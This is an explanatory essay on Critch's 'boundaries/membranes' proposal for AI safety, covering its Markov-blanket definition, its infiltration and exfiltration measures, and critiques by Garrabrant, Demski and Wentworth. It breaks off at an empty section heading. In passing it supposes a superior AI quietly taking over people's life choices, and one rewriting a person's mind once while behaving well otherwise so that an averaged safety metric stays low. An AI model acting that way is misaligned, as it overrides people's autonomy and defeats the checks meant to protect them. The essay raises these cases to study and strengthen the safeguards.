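# Boundaries and membranes as definitions of a protected human sphere

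## The idea of a boundary that a superior mind must not cross

In AI safety, a boundary, which some writers call a membrane, is the layer that approximately separates a living system, such as a cell or a person, causally from the rest of the world. Since 2022, a small group of researchers has proposed protecting people from far more capable artificial minds by defining each person's boundary in the mathematics of causation and information, then forbidding those minds to cross it. Most of the group starts from a mathematical definition by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher. Chris Lakin collected and explained the work and helped organise meetings about it. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, wants to make boundaries part of the safety specification of powerful AI systems.

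### The problem

A mind far better than a person at understanding and planning could take over that person's life. A hostile one could kill, imprison or deceive them. A kind one might conclude that it knows which job, diet or spouse would suit them best, and arrange it so smoothly that they never notice they have lost the choice. Even a well-meaning mind therefore needs to know which parts of a life belong to the person living it.

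Nobody could check whether a machine had obeyed the instruction "do not interfere with people", because almost anything a powerful system does will affect someone. Building a power station changes the price of copper, and answering a question changes what the person who asked believes. Forbidding all influence would therefore forbid all action, and forbidding only "undue" influence would leave the machine to decide what is undue. Proposals that an AI should "minimise side effects" are vague in the same way. In a 2022 plan for the company Encultured AI, which Lakin excerpts in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Critch held that many such proposals become more specific when restated as a demand to respect boundaries.

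Critch sees a precedent in the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), he treats the scientific establishment as a kind of superhuman intelligence, and the report as a direct account of how such an intelligence should treat human beings. It must respect their autonomy, meaning their ability to make decisions. The comparison illustrates well what people would want from a superior mind. It helps less with enforcement, because courts and funders oversee scientists and it is unclear who would oversee the machine.

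### What Critch means by a boundary

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, gives six examples:

- a cell membrane;
- a person's skin;
- a fence around a family's yard;
- a digital firewall around a local network;
- a lasting separation between two social groups;
- a national border.

In each case a physical or cognitive layer separates a living system from its environment. Critch counts families and states as living systems. He cautions, "I don't just mean an arbitrary constraint or social norm." The layer has to mark a real division in the world that does not depend entirely on the judgement of the system inside it.

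Norms are rules about how to treat a boundary that already exists. Critch imagines Alex, who wants to hug his boss in a culture where people ask before touching. The boss's personal space is the boundary, and asking permission is the protocol for crossing it. Critch's later post *Acausal normalcy* (2023) contrasts the rule that visitors should get consent before entering a home with the rule that people should copy each season's fashions. He thinks many people find the fashion rule shallower because it protects no boundary, though he acknowledges that he leaves out the argument for that conclusion.

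Some of the six examples support the warning better than others. A cell membrane works regardless of what anyone thinks about it. A garden fence that a child could climb works mostly because the neighbours accept it, and long stretches of many national borders are lines on a map that officials enforce. Critch's claim to have found something firmer than convention is strongest for the cell and the skin. A person's mind has no visible membrane, so there the claim depends on the mathematics.

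The word "boundaries" has caused some of the confusion. Lakin often writes "membranes" because readers kept taking "boundaries" to mean etiquette or personal limits. Critch deliberately kept "boundaries" because he thought readers of LessWrong, the forum where he published, underrated how often social norms are about membranes, and he wanted the word to correct that. In the first post, he also wrote that whether AI causes human extinction is very much a question of whether certain boundaries hold, including those of the human body and mind and those around the territories and computer networks that civilisation depends on.

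### Boundaries before preferences

Much work on AI alignment starts from preferences. It tries to find out what people want and then build a machine that pursues it. Critch wants "to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences", mainly because outsiders can observe boundaries. An observer can look for a boundary by measuring how much information passes between one part of the world and another, but has to infer a preference from behaviour, and the same behaviour can be consistent with many preferences. Someone who eats a third slice of cake may want the cake, or may be trying to stop and failing.

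A second reason is that boundaries may be easier to agree on. Human beings and an alien mind may never share an idea of the good life, but both could have the concepts of information and causation, and could use them to see roughly where a human being ends. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch suggests that preferences which can draw on such widely shared concepts are more likely to be generally accepted than idiosyncratic ones. He calls this speculation and thinks there is a theorem in it, but he has not stated one.

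Respecting a boundary also requires less specification. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), Lakin gives the example of a bacterium, whose boundary can be respected by leaving its membrane intact, without asking what the bacterium would like. Lakin says this provides only bare safety and control over what lies inside the membrane, and does not make good things happen outside. Dalrymple finds this modesty attractive. In January 2023 he wrote that defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings is "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic as 'human values'".

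It is unclear how far this approach can do without preferences. A comment under Lakin's post gives the example of a cell and a virus. Viruses generally do not tear through the membrane; the cell lets them in, much as it lets in nutrients. Measuring what passes through the membrane may therefore not tell the two apart, and the natural way to do so is to say that the virus is bad for the cell. Critch has a partial reply, since he defines a living system as one whose decisions keep it going, and a virus wrecks that process while a nutrient feeds it. This reply appeals to the cell's functioning without mentioning preferences. But in *Acausal normalcy* he says that respecting a boundary means approaching it in a way that depends on the consent of whoever is on the other side, and consent looks much like an expressed preference. The more defensible claim seems to be that measurement can find a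 boundary and register what crosses it, but that something more is needed to determine which crossings are wrong.

### Diagrams, bits and blankets

The measurement uses a few standard tools from statistics, including causal diagrams, an approach Critch takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal diagram represents each variable as a point, and an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. If someone intervened to change X while holding everything else in the diagram fixed, Y would tend to change. If no arrow runs from X to Z, then X can affect Z only through other variables.

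Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in a closed room. A display outside the room shows the result, and a clerk who can see only the display writes it on a note. The diagram is a chain of three variables:

coin → display → note

Neither link is perfect. The display is right 90% of the time, and the clerk copies the display correctly 90% of the time.

Mutual information is a measure, in bits, of how much knowing one variable tells about another. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so before anyone looks, the coin holds 1 bit of uncertainty. For a question whose answer is "yes" with probability p, the uncertainty is

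H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The mutual information between the coin and a copy of it is the uncertainty about the coin before seeing the copy, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A perfect copy leaves no uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit. A copy that is right 90% of the time leaves H(0.9), about 0.47 bits, so it carries about 0.53 bits. A copy that is right half the time carries nothing. A copy that is always wrong carries a full bit, because anyone who knows it is always wrong can reverse it. Mutual information measures dependence, regardless of whether the message is true or useful.

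The note agrees with the coin when both links work or both fail, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Their mutual information is therefore about 0.32 bits, so the note and the coin are not independent. But an observer who already knows what the display showed learns nothing more about the coin from the note, because the clerk's errors have nothing to do with how the coin fell. The coin and the note are conditionally independent given the display, which means that the conditional mutual information I(coin; note | display) is zero bits.

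If the wall has a window, the clerk can ignore the display and write down how the coin actually landed. An observer who knows the display still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin, and the note removes all of it, so the conditional mutual information rises from zero to 0.47 bits. This increase shows that the coin influences the note through a side channel, a route that bypasses the display. The observer can calculate the increase without knowing what the clerk wants. Critch hopes the same kind of calculation will work for the boundaries of organisms.

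In the room without a window, the display is a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables separating two sides such that, for anyone who knows their values, learning about one side gives no further information about the other. In a larger diagram, the standard blanket around a single variable contains its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. The other causes are included because they can give information about the variable once the effect is known. For example, rain and a sprinkler may be independent, but someone who sees wet grass and then learns that it did not rain has learned something about the sprinkler.

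For a person, the coin corresponds to the outside world, the display to the senses and the note to the person's thoughts. Thoughts also affect the world through speech and movement, so a person's blanket needs an active part as well as a passive one. Theoretical biologists use the same division, which *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives as a partition into internal, sensory, active and external variables. No real organism has a perfect blanket, so Critch's definition is approximate and includes measures of inward leakage (infiltration) and outward leakage (exfiltration).

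Two limits of these tools qualify the claim that anyone can find a boundary by counting. Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't show whether the coin influences the note or the reverse. To learn that, an observer needs experiments or some knowledge of the mechanism. A Markov blanket also depends on which variables are in the diagram, so the counting is objective only after someone has chosen them. If the observer combines the display and the note into one variable, for example, the coin is linked directly to that variable, with no blanket between them.

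### How the proposal developed

Critch came to boundaries from game theory. In a July 2022 post, he argued that bargaining theory doesn't explain what each party can safely fall back on if talks fail, and that boundaries could supply an explanation. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and many biologists had long understood that boundaries are important to living things. Critch agreed, but replied that he was criticising economics and game theory, which had not yet taken up the idea. He published the mathematical definition in October 2022 and a survey of alignment problems in terms of boundaries in December. Dalrymple had taken up the idea by August 2022, when he sketched a "night-watchman" AI that would only protect people's boundaries and basic resources. By December, boundaries were part of his Open Agency Architecture,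 a plan for building powerful AI under formal safety guarantees. Lakin documents this in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023). "MVP" stands for "minimum viable product", a term from the software industry, and here means the least morality a first powerful system would need. In a dialogue with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Dalrymple credited the mathematics to Critch and said he ultimately wanted to formalise injunctions against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, shutting them out of cooperation.

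Two workshops followed. Thirteen people, including Critch, Dalrymple and Lakin, attended the first on 10–12 February 2024, according to Lakin's newsletter on the dialogue and the workshop (2024). It aimed to work out what one might want boundaries for. The second, in April, drew more mathematicians and aimed at a concrete model. A $40,000 grant from the blogger Scott Alexander helped pay for it, and Lakin gave out the rest as three grants of $3,000 to $4,100, one of them for further work on defining autonomy and boundaries.

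The April meeting produced several write-ups and no agreed definition. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) describes why progress was slow. After a talk on control theory, a small group listed every key word and symbol the speaker had used, and discovered that each of them had been silently translating the list into a different branch of mathematics. They had come to argue about "boundary" and "boundary violation" but ended up negotiating the meanings of "system" and "dynamics". The group then proposed common definitions for an interface, a system with a given interface, and an interaction between systems. It still had to define, among other things, the space of states a system can be in, time, and what it means to be part of a system. Critch had already made a choice on each of these in his October 2022 definition.

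## Critch's definition of a person's boundary

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a living system and its boundary together. A living system, such as a person, has four properties:

- It is a part of the world.
- It has a boundary that approximately separates its inside, causally, from everything else.
- The boundary has active features, which direct influence outward, and passive features, which direct influence inward.
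- The boundary and the inside together make decisions that keep all four of these properties going.

Critch deliberately makes the last property refer to itself. He thinks systems whose decisions preserve their own decision-making last longer than others, and so become more common.

### The world, one step at a time

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the past affects the future only through the present. Let W be the state of the world now and W′ its state one step later. W describes everything, down to the last molecule, so it includes anything that could affect W′. For instance, a burning fuse is part of the present state, and an observer who knows about the fuse doesn't need to know who lit it to predict what happens next. If chance plays a part, W only gives a probability for each possible W′. Critch acknowledges that a single sequence of time steps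 leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but he doesn't think this makes the concept useless.

He then splits W into four variables. V is the inside, or viscera. A is the active boundary, the part that the inside mainly controls, such as a person's speech and movement. P is the passive boundary, the part that the environment mainly controls, such as the state of the retina and the eardrums. E is the environment. The four variables together must account for all of W without counting anything twice, but they need not be separate regions of space.

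Each of the four could influence each of the four at the next step, which makes sixteen possible arrows. Critch's diagram leaves out four of them:

| | Next inside, V′ | Next action, A′ | Next perception, P′ | Next environment, E′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **V now** | allowed | allowed | absent | absent |
| **A now** | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **P now** | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
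| **E now** | absent | absent | allowed | allowed |

Someone who reads a question and answers aloud uses only the allowed arrows. The ink affects the retina, the retina affects the person's thoughts, the thoughts move the mouth, and the mouth moves the air. An electrode that stimulates the brain directly would add an arrow from E to V′. A stranger who grabs the person's wrist and moves the hand would add an arrow from E to A′. A scanner that reads a thought before the person acts on it would add an arrow from V to E′. An arrow from V to P′ is harder to picture, because it would require something like a thought that changed the image on the retina without moving the eye.

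*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), Lakin's plain-language account of Critch's definition, gives two examples of real leaks across a person's boundary. Viruses in the air can affect people in ways they cannot control, and brain waves spread into the surroundings. Lakin adds that people work to reduce such leaks. They would take better immunity to viruses if it were cheap, and they would probably try to evade someone who could predict them too well.

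### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch measures these leaks with conditional mutual information, the quantity that revealed the clerk's window:

Infiltration = Agg I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

"Agg" stands for some way of combining the values from all time steps into one number, such as an average or a maximum.

Infiltration is the number of bits by which knowing the environment would improve an observer's prediction of a person's next inner state and action, when the observer already knows everything about the person's inside and boundary. If the environment affects the person only through the senses, the observer's knowledge of P already accounts for that influence, and infiltration is zero. A lie the person hears therefore adds nothing to infiltration, however skilfully designed.

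Exfiltration is the number of bits that knowing the person's inside would add to an observer's prediction of what the environment and the person's senses will do next. The observer already knows the environment and the boundary. Exfiltration is zero if thoughts affect the world only through actions. If it is above zero, the person loses privacy, because something outside is responding to thoughts they have not expressed.

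Critch calls a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket" for short. It is directed because it has one channel for inward influence and another for outward, whereas an ordinary Markov blanket is symmetric between its two sides.

### A worked example

Suppose each of the four variables is a coin that shows heads or tails. At every step:

- E′ is a new toss of a fair coin.
- P′ copies E.
- A′ copies V.
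- V′ copies P with probability 0.9 and copies E directly with probability 0.1.

If V′ always copied P, the boundary would be perfect, and the result of each toss would reach the inside in two steps, through the senses. The direct copying, which happens a tenth of the time, is a side channel.

The calculation of infiltration in one step starts with an observer who knows V, A and P. A′ repeats V, so the observer is uncertain only about V′. P shows the previous toss, which doesn't help predict the present one. V′ matches P whenever it copies P and half the time when it copies E, so the probability of a match is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The observer's uncertainty about V′ is therefore H(0.05), about 0.286 bits.

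Now let the observer see E as well. Half the time E matches P, and then V′ is certain, because both routes deliver the same result. The other half of the time V′ differs from P with probability 0.1, which leaves H(0.1), about 0.469 bits. The average uncertainty that remains is half of that. So

I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P) = H(0.05) − H(0.1)/2 ≈ 0.052 bits a step.

Exfiltration is zero because P′ copies E, which the observer of the environment already knows, and E′ is a fresh toss that nothing inside the person helps predict.

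A whole bit takes the direct route a tenth of the time, so the observer would learn 0.1 bits if V′ were labeled with the route its value took. Because V′ has no such label, the observer often cannot tell a leaked value from one that came through the senses, and learns only about half as much.

### Interference that leaves infiltration at zero

A small change to the example shows a weakness in the measure of infiltration. Suppose someone starts the coin on a random side and then turns it over at every step instead of tossing it. P runs one step behind E, so P now always shows the opposite of E. E therefore adds no information to P, and infiltration falls to exactly zero. But the side channel still determines the inner state a tenth of the time, and it now always puts in the opposite of what the senses reported.

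Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) describe the general problem in *Quantifying causal influences*. If X is a copy of Z and both might influence Y, the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Z is zero, even when X influences Y strongly. They propose a measure that compares the system as it is with a version in which the arrow from X to Y is cut and Y receives independent random values in place of X. For the freshly tossed coin, their measure and Critch's both give 0.052 bits. For the coin that someone turns over at each step, theirs gives about 0.03 bits and Critch's gives zero.

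They also distinguish the influence that X actually has, which mutual information measures, from the influence it could have, which channel capacity measures. Channel capacity is the most information that any pattern of inputs could send. The side channel in the example has a capacity of about 0.055 bits a step in both versions. Janzing and colleagues prefer to measure actual influence, because capacity can depend on inputs that rarely or never occur and are therefore hard to study. Their preference is sensible for a scientist watching a natural system, but capacity seems the better guide for protection against a mind that chooses its inputs, since such a mind could make its interference predictable.

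James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) explain the problem in *Information Flows?*. Conditioning on a variable removes information that both sources provide and adds information that only the two together provide, so it does not simply subtract the variable's influence. The coin that someone turns over at each step illustrates the removal. To illustrate the addition, suppose a person privately tosses a coin to make a choice, and an outsider reverses the choice whenever a second coin lands heads. The second coin alone gives no information about the final choice, but it gives a full bit to an observer who knows the first toss, so infiltration is one bit. James and colleagues object to attributing that bit to one source when it depends on both. This matters little for Critch's purpose, because the outsider really did reverse the person's choice. It is more serious that the measure misses predictable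 interference.

### Decision rules

So far nothing in the definition requires the system to make decisions. Critch adds this with a decision rule, a function that takes the present inside, action and perception and gives a probability for each possible next inside and action:

r : (V, A, P) → probabilities for (V′, A′)

The true probabilities may also depend on E. A decision rule leaves E out, so it describes the person as taking in the world through the senses and then responding.

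Critch next needs a measure of how badly a rule describes the system. He suggests, among other options, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra surprise, in bits, of an observer who predicts with the rule instead of the true probabilities. He requires only that the error be zero exactly when the rule matches the true probabilities for every combination of V, A, P and E. A perfect rule therefore implies zero infiltration, because if the same rule is right whatever the environment is doing, learning about the environment cannot improve a prediction.

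With the Kullback–Leibler measure, the lowest average error that any rule can achieve in a given step equals the infiltration in that step. The best rule averages over the environments that the person might be in, and its remaining error is the surprise that knowing the actual environment would have removed. In the example with the fresh coin, the best rule is "match P with probability 0.95", which has an error of 0.052 bits. The rule "match P with probability 0.9" has an error of about 0.076 bits.

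An average prediction error of zero does not rule out interference. For the coin that someone turns over at each step, the rule "match P with probability 0.9" predicts perfectly, and an observer would attribute the mistakes to the person's own absent-mindedness. Critch's strict condition catches the problem, because the rule would be wrong if E ever matched P. But E never matches P in that world, so an error averaged over the states that actually occur would be zero. To discover the interference, someone would have to set E by hand and see what changed.

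Critch stresses that the error measures only how well the rule predicts what the system will do. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the system has good judgement. For example, a rule can describe a compulsive gambler's behaviour as accurately as a careful saver's.

### Keeping the rule true

For a rule to keep fitting over time, Critch requires that infiltration stay fairly low and that the system's own states and actions not make the rule false. A cell, for example, pumps ions and repairs its membrane. If it stopped, its contents would mix with the surroundings, and no rule based on the inside and the membrane alone would predict them. The cell's decisions therefore help it remain a thing that makes decisions, as the fourth property in the definition requires.

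How strict this condition is depends on which decision rules Critch allows. V contains every molecule of a person's inside, so the decision rule could simply be "the laws of physics, applied to the body". As long as little leaked in from outside, that rule would fit a living person and would still fit after a fatal heart attack, so death would not count as a failure of the rule. To exclude this, the rule would have to come from a restricted family, such as rules that describe someone perceiving, weighing options and acting. Critch does assume a family of rules with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, but he leaves the choice of family open. Much of what it means to preserve a person, as opposed to a body, depends on that choice.

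The environment has a matching description, which Critch calls a situation rule:

s : (A, P, E) → probabilities for (P′, E′)

The situation rule predicts the surroundings and the person's perceptions without using the person's inner state, and it can be exact only if exfiltration is zero. It continues to fit only if the environment doesn't behave in ways that destroy the fit. Critch calls such an environment "sufficiently hospitable". He suggests that this could serve as a definition of having a niche, an idea he had earlier applied to jobs and work-life balance. An organism survives only if its decision rule and its situation rule both remain roughly true, so a fish that makes excellent decisions will still die if its pond dries up.

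### Adding up leaks over time

Critch leaves the choice of aggregate open and suggests an average, a discounted average or a maximum. This choice can change which of two people is judged to have suffered the greater intrusion.

Three hypothetical people each live for a million steps. The first has the steady leak from the coin example. The second has a perfect boundary except at one step, when 20 bits get in, enough to pick out one message from about a million. The third has a one-in-a-million chance of the same 20-bit intrusion at every step, so it happens about once in a lifetime, at an unpredictable step.

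| Leak | Average, bits a step | Maximum, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Steady leak from the coin example | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 20 bits at one known step | 0.00002 | 20 |
| 20 bits with a one-in-a-million chance at each step | a few hundred-thousandths | a few hundred-thousandths |

The steady leak is about 2,600 times worse than the single intrusion when measured by the average, but the single intrusion is nearly 400 times worse when measured by the maximum. Under an average, an AI system could rewrite a person's mind once if it behaved perfectly for the rest of that person's life. A maximum prevents this, but after one large leak, any number of further leaks up to the same size don't increase it.

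The last row shows that even the maximum can fail. Mutual information is an average over everything that might happen, so an unlikely intrusion adds very little to it at any step. The second and third people may have lived through exactly the same events, yet their maximum infiltration differs by a factor of several hundred thousand, only because an observer could foresee when one intrusion would happen but not the other. Ruling out rare catastrophes would require a limit on the worst case as well as on the average over possible histories.

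A discounted average gives less weight to later steps, so a person's later years would have almost no protection. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, a 20-bit leak at the first step contributes 0.2 bits to the average, while the same leak a thousand steps later contributes less than 0.00001 bits.

### What bits leave out

Even with a suitable aggregate, the number of bits is a poor guide to how much an intrusion matters. A radio command that switches off a pacemaker carries at most one bit. An X-ray alters molecules throughout the tissue it passes through, and since V includes every molecule, recording which ones it altered would take an enormous number of bits, nearly all of them irrelevant to the person's life. Critch notes that his variables describe literally everything, and he mentions that compressed versions could be used later. Infiltration needs some compression to be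 a useful measure, because otherwise it would mostly reflect the outside world's influence on individual molecules rather than on anything people care about. But whoever chooses the compression also decides what counts as a difference in a person's mind.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to separate "meaningful bits" from "meaningless bits". They scramble the relation between a system and its environment and see whether the system becomes less able to survive. For example, suppose some birds have hidden food in a forest and remember where it is. If someone moved the birds to other forests at random, their memories would be useless and more of them would die over the following year. Their information about the forest is therefore valuable. If someone moved rocks from field to field, the rocks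 would last just as long, so a rock's relation to its field has no such value. The meaningful bits are the smallest amount of information that would keep the system as able to survive as it is now.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test could also help exclude stones, because a stone doesn't use information about its surroundings to keep itself in existence. Critch's conditions do not clearly exclude stones, since "stay as you are" is a decision rule and fits a stone very well.

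Survival, however, is too narrow a measure of intrusions into a person's life. Comparing how a person fares with a leak intact and with it scrambled would detect the command to the pacemaker. But an implant that secretly changed a person's religion might not affect their health, in which case the test would find no meaningful bits. The test could also miss imprisonment, since a prisoner can live as long as a free person. Counting such cases would require replacing survival with a broader idea of what it means to continue as the person one is, which leads back to the unsettled choice of a family of decision rules.

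### Garrabrant's objections

Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher who works on the mathematics of agents, praised the definition highly in the comments. He had been treating the separation between inside and outside as symmetrical, and the post persuaded him that this was an important mistake. He also had several objections.

He doubted that a boundary splits cleanly into active and passive parts. He suggested defining the active part as the smallest part that carries all the influence from the inside, and the passive part as the smallest part that carries all the influence from the environment. The two could then overlap. Critch replied that his description allows each part to be a little of both, and that the Shapley value could settle where each feature belongs. The Shapley value is a game-theory method for dividing credit among contributors. Each contributor's share is the average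 of what it adds when it joins the others, taken over every possible order of joining.

Suppose, for illustration, that credit is measured in bits of predictive power. A person's inner state alone gives 0.5 bits about where their hand will be next, the environment alone gives 0.2 bits, and the two together give 1 bit. The inner state adds 0.5 bits if it is counted first and 0.8 bits if it is counted second, so its share is the average, 0.65 bits. The environment's share is the remaining 0.35 bits. Because the inner state has the larger share, the hand belongs to the active boundary.

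Garrabrant conceded that he had been responding to an older draft, but he still found the exact division into A and P unrealistic. Some features may be controlled by both sides or by neither. If neither the inside nor the environment predicts a feature alone but the two together determine it, each gets half a bit and the Shapley values tie. With a rule for ties, Critch's method can always produce a division, but this doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. Suppose a hand follows its owner half the time and someone else's pull the other half. If the hand is in A, the other person's pull is infiltration of about 0.31 bits per step, and if it is in P, the owner's control is exfiltration of the same size. Two people shaking hands would break each other's boundaries under either classification.

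Garrabrant also objected to treating the parts of the world as fixed nodes. In *boundaries vs frames* (2022), he distinguishes boundaries, which divide up the objects in the world, from frames, which divide up its possible states, and he regards frames as more basic. For example, two coins have four possible joint states, which one can describe by giving the face of each coin, or by giving the face of the first coin and whether the two match. Both descriptions are complete, but whether the coins match isn't an object one could draw a line around. Physical organisms are easy to divide into objects, but genes, ideas and algorithms are not, and he expects organisms made of information to become more powerful than physical ones. In his view, starting with a ready-made list of objects means that half the work of finding the boundaries is already done.

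Critch largely agreed. He wants boundaries to include social ones, which are hard to express in terms of particles. He proposed calling a piece of the object space a "part" and a piece of the state space a "factor". His definition already divides states, since V, A, P and E need not be places. But it uses the same division at every step, which is a problem if the variables are places and the person walks across the room. Garrabrant adds that there may be several useful divisions but no single finer division from which all of them can be built.

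He would also count the boundary as part of both the agent and the environment, whereas Critch gives it its own variables. The agent's state and the environment's state must then include the same boundary state. Suppose the boundary has two states, each compatible with two states of the rest of the agent and three states of the rest of the environment. The world then has 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12 possible states. For a given boundary state, every compatible state of the rest of the agent can occur with every compatible state of the rest of the environment. This is a version of the Markov blanket condition that uses possibilities instead of probabilities. It seems to be more a different way of classifying the boundary than a rival theory.

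Garrabrant's deepest objection is to how the definition treats time. He avoids models in which an agent persists through a timeline that exists independently of it. He thinks time and boundaries are both mainly about one thing screening off another, so a theory that assumes time in order to define boundaries may have the order wrong. He admits that this objection is hard to act on, and that a simple notion of time is better than saying nothing.

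The coin example shows that the length of the time step also has practical consequences. Suppose V′ always copies P, so that the boundary is perfect, but an observer records the world only at every second step. A toss now passes from the environment through the senses to the inside between records. The observer sees E influence the next recorded V without any trace in the recorded P, and calculates an infiltration of one full bit, although nothing about the person has changed. In the same way, if the step is longer than the time a signal takes to get from the eye to the brain, ordinary seeing counts as infiltration. Critch thought that the length of the step was not crucial and could wait for later work.

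### Cartesian frames and active inference

Critch compares his definition with Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, from 2020, which describe an agent by the options available to it, the possible environments, and the world that results from each combination of option and environment. Cartesian frames contain no sequence of moments. Critch describes his approach as similar but extended in time, with the agent further divided into an inside and a boundary. He avoids the word "agent" because many living systems do not pursue goals in any strong sense.

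Critch's definition is closer to Friston's active inference, a theory of living things as systems that perceive and act to keep their sensations in line with what they expect. In *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020), internal states cannot influence the sensory part of the blanket, and external states cannot influence the active part. Internal and external states also cannot influence each other directly, so the paper rules out the same four arrows as Critch's diagram. Critch built his version from scratch because he found Friston's writing unclear about what counts as a decision or an action. After finishing his second draft, he came across an almost identical diagram in a 2022 book by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, which he found encouraging.

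The conditions differ in an important way, however. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) explain in *Causal blankets* that writers on active inference usually require the inside and the outside to be independent at a single moment, given the state of the blanket at that moment. This excludes ordinary memory. A traveller who saw a mountain years ago may remember its shape while sitting at home with closed eyes. The memory matches the mountain, but nothing in the traveller's present senses or actions accounts for the match. Critch's conditions allow such memories because they connect one step with the next. An observer who knows the traveller's inner state already knows the memory, so also knowing the mountain's shape would not improve a prediction of the traveller's next thought.

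Rosas and colleagues also define their blankets across time, and their analysis reveals a gap in Critch's definition. Critch says that a perfect information boundary exists when infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, but this holds only if chance acts on the two sides separately. Suppose a single random event, with no cause in the present state of the world, determines both the next inner state, V′, and the next environment, E′. Knowing E does not help to predict V′, and knowing V does not help to predict E′, so both measures are zero. Yet V′ and E′ match perfectly, and the boundary plays no part in this. Rosas and colleagues measure the leftover connection with a further term, the mutual information between the next states of the two sides, given the present state of both. They note that this connection can be an artifact of recording the system too rarely, or a sign that the two sides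 are too closely integrated for a division into perception and action to describe them well.

In active inference, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston treat an organism as minimising a quantity called free energy, which in practice means keeping down surprise relative to its model of the world. Critch's main objection is to this assumption. He thinks that many organisms settle for what is good enough and don't minimise anything, and that the assumption overlooks how organisms can bargain with one another to save energy and then spend it on goals of their own. In his view, organisms' tendency to keep themselves working as decision-makers is a likelier explanation of why they exist than their avoidance of surprise. The difference matters for a theory of protection because a guardian that believed people exist to avoid surprise might try to help them by making their lives monotonous. A guardian that accepted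 Critch's view would have to leave them able to make decisions, including decisions that lead to surprises.

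## Finding a person's boundary in the world

Critch's definition tests a boundary that someone has already proposed. It doesn't identify which split of the world picks out a particular person, and there are far too many splits to try them all. A model with only 20 variables, each of which could go into any of the four parts, has 4²⁰ splits, about a trillion.

Choosing the split with the least leakage also fails to pick out a person. If V contains the whole world, there is no environment left, so infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. A submarine is a less extreme case. It exchanges little information with the sea, while the sailors inside talk constantly and catch each other's colds, so a search for the tightest boundary would probably find the hull rather than any sailor's skin. Finding the sailor requires suitable variables, a way to follow a moving body, and a reason to prefer the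 sailor to the submarine.

### The grasshopper

Sam Eisenstat argued that a Markov blanket cannot follow an animal that moves in response to its surroundings. Abram Demski, who works on the mathematics of agents, published the argument in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023). Lakin illustrates it with a grasshopper in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*.

Suppose each variable in a model describes one small region of space at one moment. A grasshopper sits in the middle of three squares, and a shadow will make it hop left or right. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, so the observer must decide in advance which squares will belong to the grasshopper after the hop. Including both side squares means including empty air. Leaving both out excludes the grasshopper as soon as it hops, and including only the left square is wrong whenever it hops right.

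A Markov blanket depends on the probabilities a model gives to every possible outcome, so observing which outcome occurs doesn't help to find one. Once an observer knows the value of every variable, no variable gives any further information about another, so every set of variables is trivially a blanket.

Defining a boundary by places would also distort Critch's measurements. Suppose the grasshopper remembers the answer to one yes-or-no question, and someone draws its boundary around the middle and left squares. The observer can see the shadow, so it knows which way the grasshopper will hop. Half the time the grasshopper hops right and carries its memory into what the model treats as the environment. This gives an average of half a bit of exfiltration, although nothing has leaked out of the grasshopper.

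The argument affects almost anything that people would call an agent. A boulder and a train that keeps perfectly to its timetable are exceptions, because an observer can draw a blanket along a known path. Demski saw that a model could avoid the problem by including a variable for the grasshopper at each moment, wherever it is. But whoever builds that model has already found the grasshopper and doesn't need a blanket to locate it.

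John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents, replied that Demski's idea of a blanket was too narrow. Demski had assumed a "structural" blanket, a set of points that cuts a causal diagram in two. Wentworth required only a random variable that makes two parts of the world conditionally independent, and this variable could be calculated from many regions at once. For example, "the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is" has a definite value whichever way the grasshopper hops.

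Wentworth then raised the objection he had expected to hear, that someone who doesn't know where the agent will be presumably doesn't know which variable is its blanket. He concluded that agents' boundaries are still basically Markov blankets, but that the simplest version of the idea is missing something about the agent's location. Demski thought this conceded too much, because a person can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on make up a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

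Demski added a note to the post conceding that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. Lakin marked his own summary of the criticism as no longer endorsed. Demski still held that Wentworth's version has a drawback. Critch wants to talk about inputs and outputs, which are causal ideas, and it seems hard to recover them from random variables with no clear relation to a causal diagram. According to Demski, Eisenstat was "somewhat satisfied" by the reply but thought it raised many questions.

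Wentworth's reply shows that a moving animal can have a blanket, but someone still has to find the calculation that picks out a skin from a description of millions of small regions, which is the original search in another form. Demski's remaining worry also matters in practice. An experimenter can heat one region of space, but to heat "the grasshopper's surface, wherever it is" they must first locate the grasshopper and then choose between shining a lamp on it and moving it into the sun, which might have quite different effects. Only an experiment can reveal perfectly predictable interference, so a boundary on which nobody can experiment cleanly would be a weak basis for protection.

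### Lines on a map

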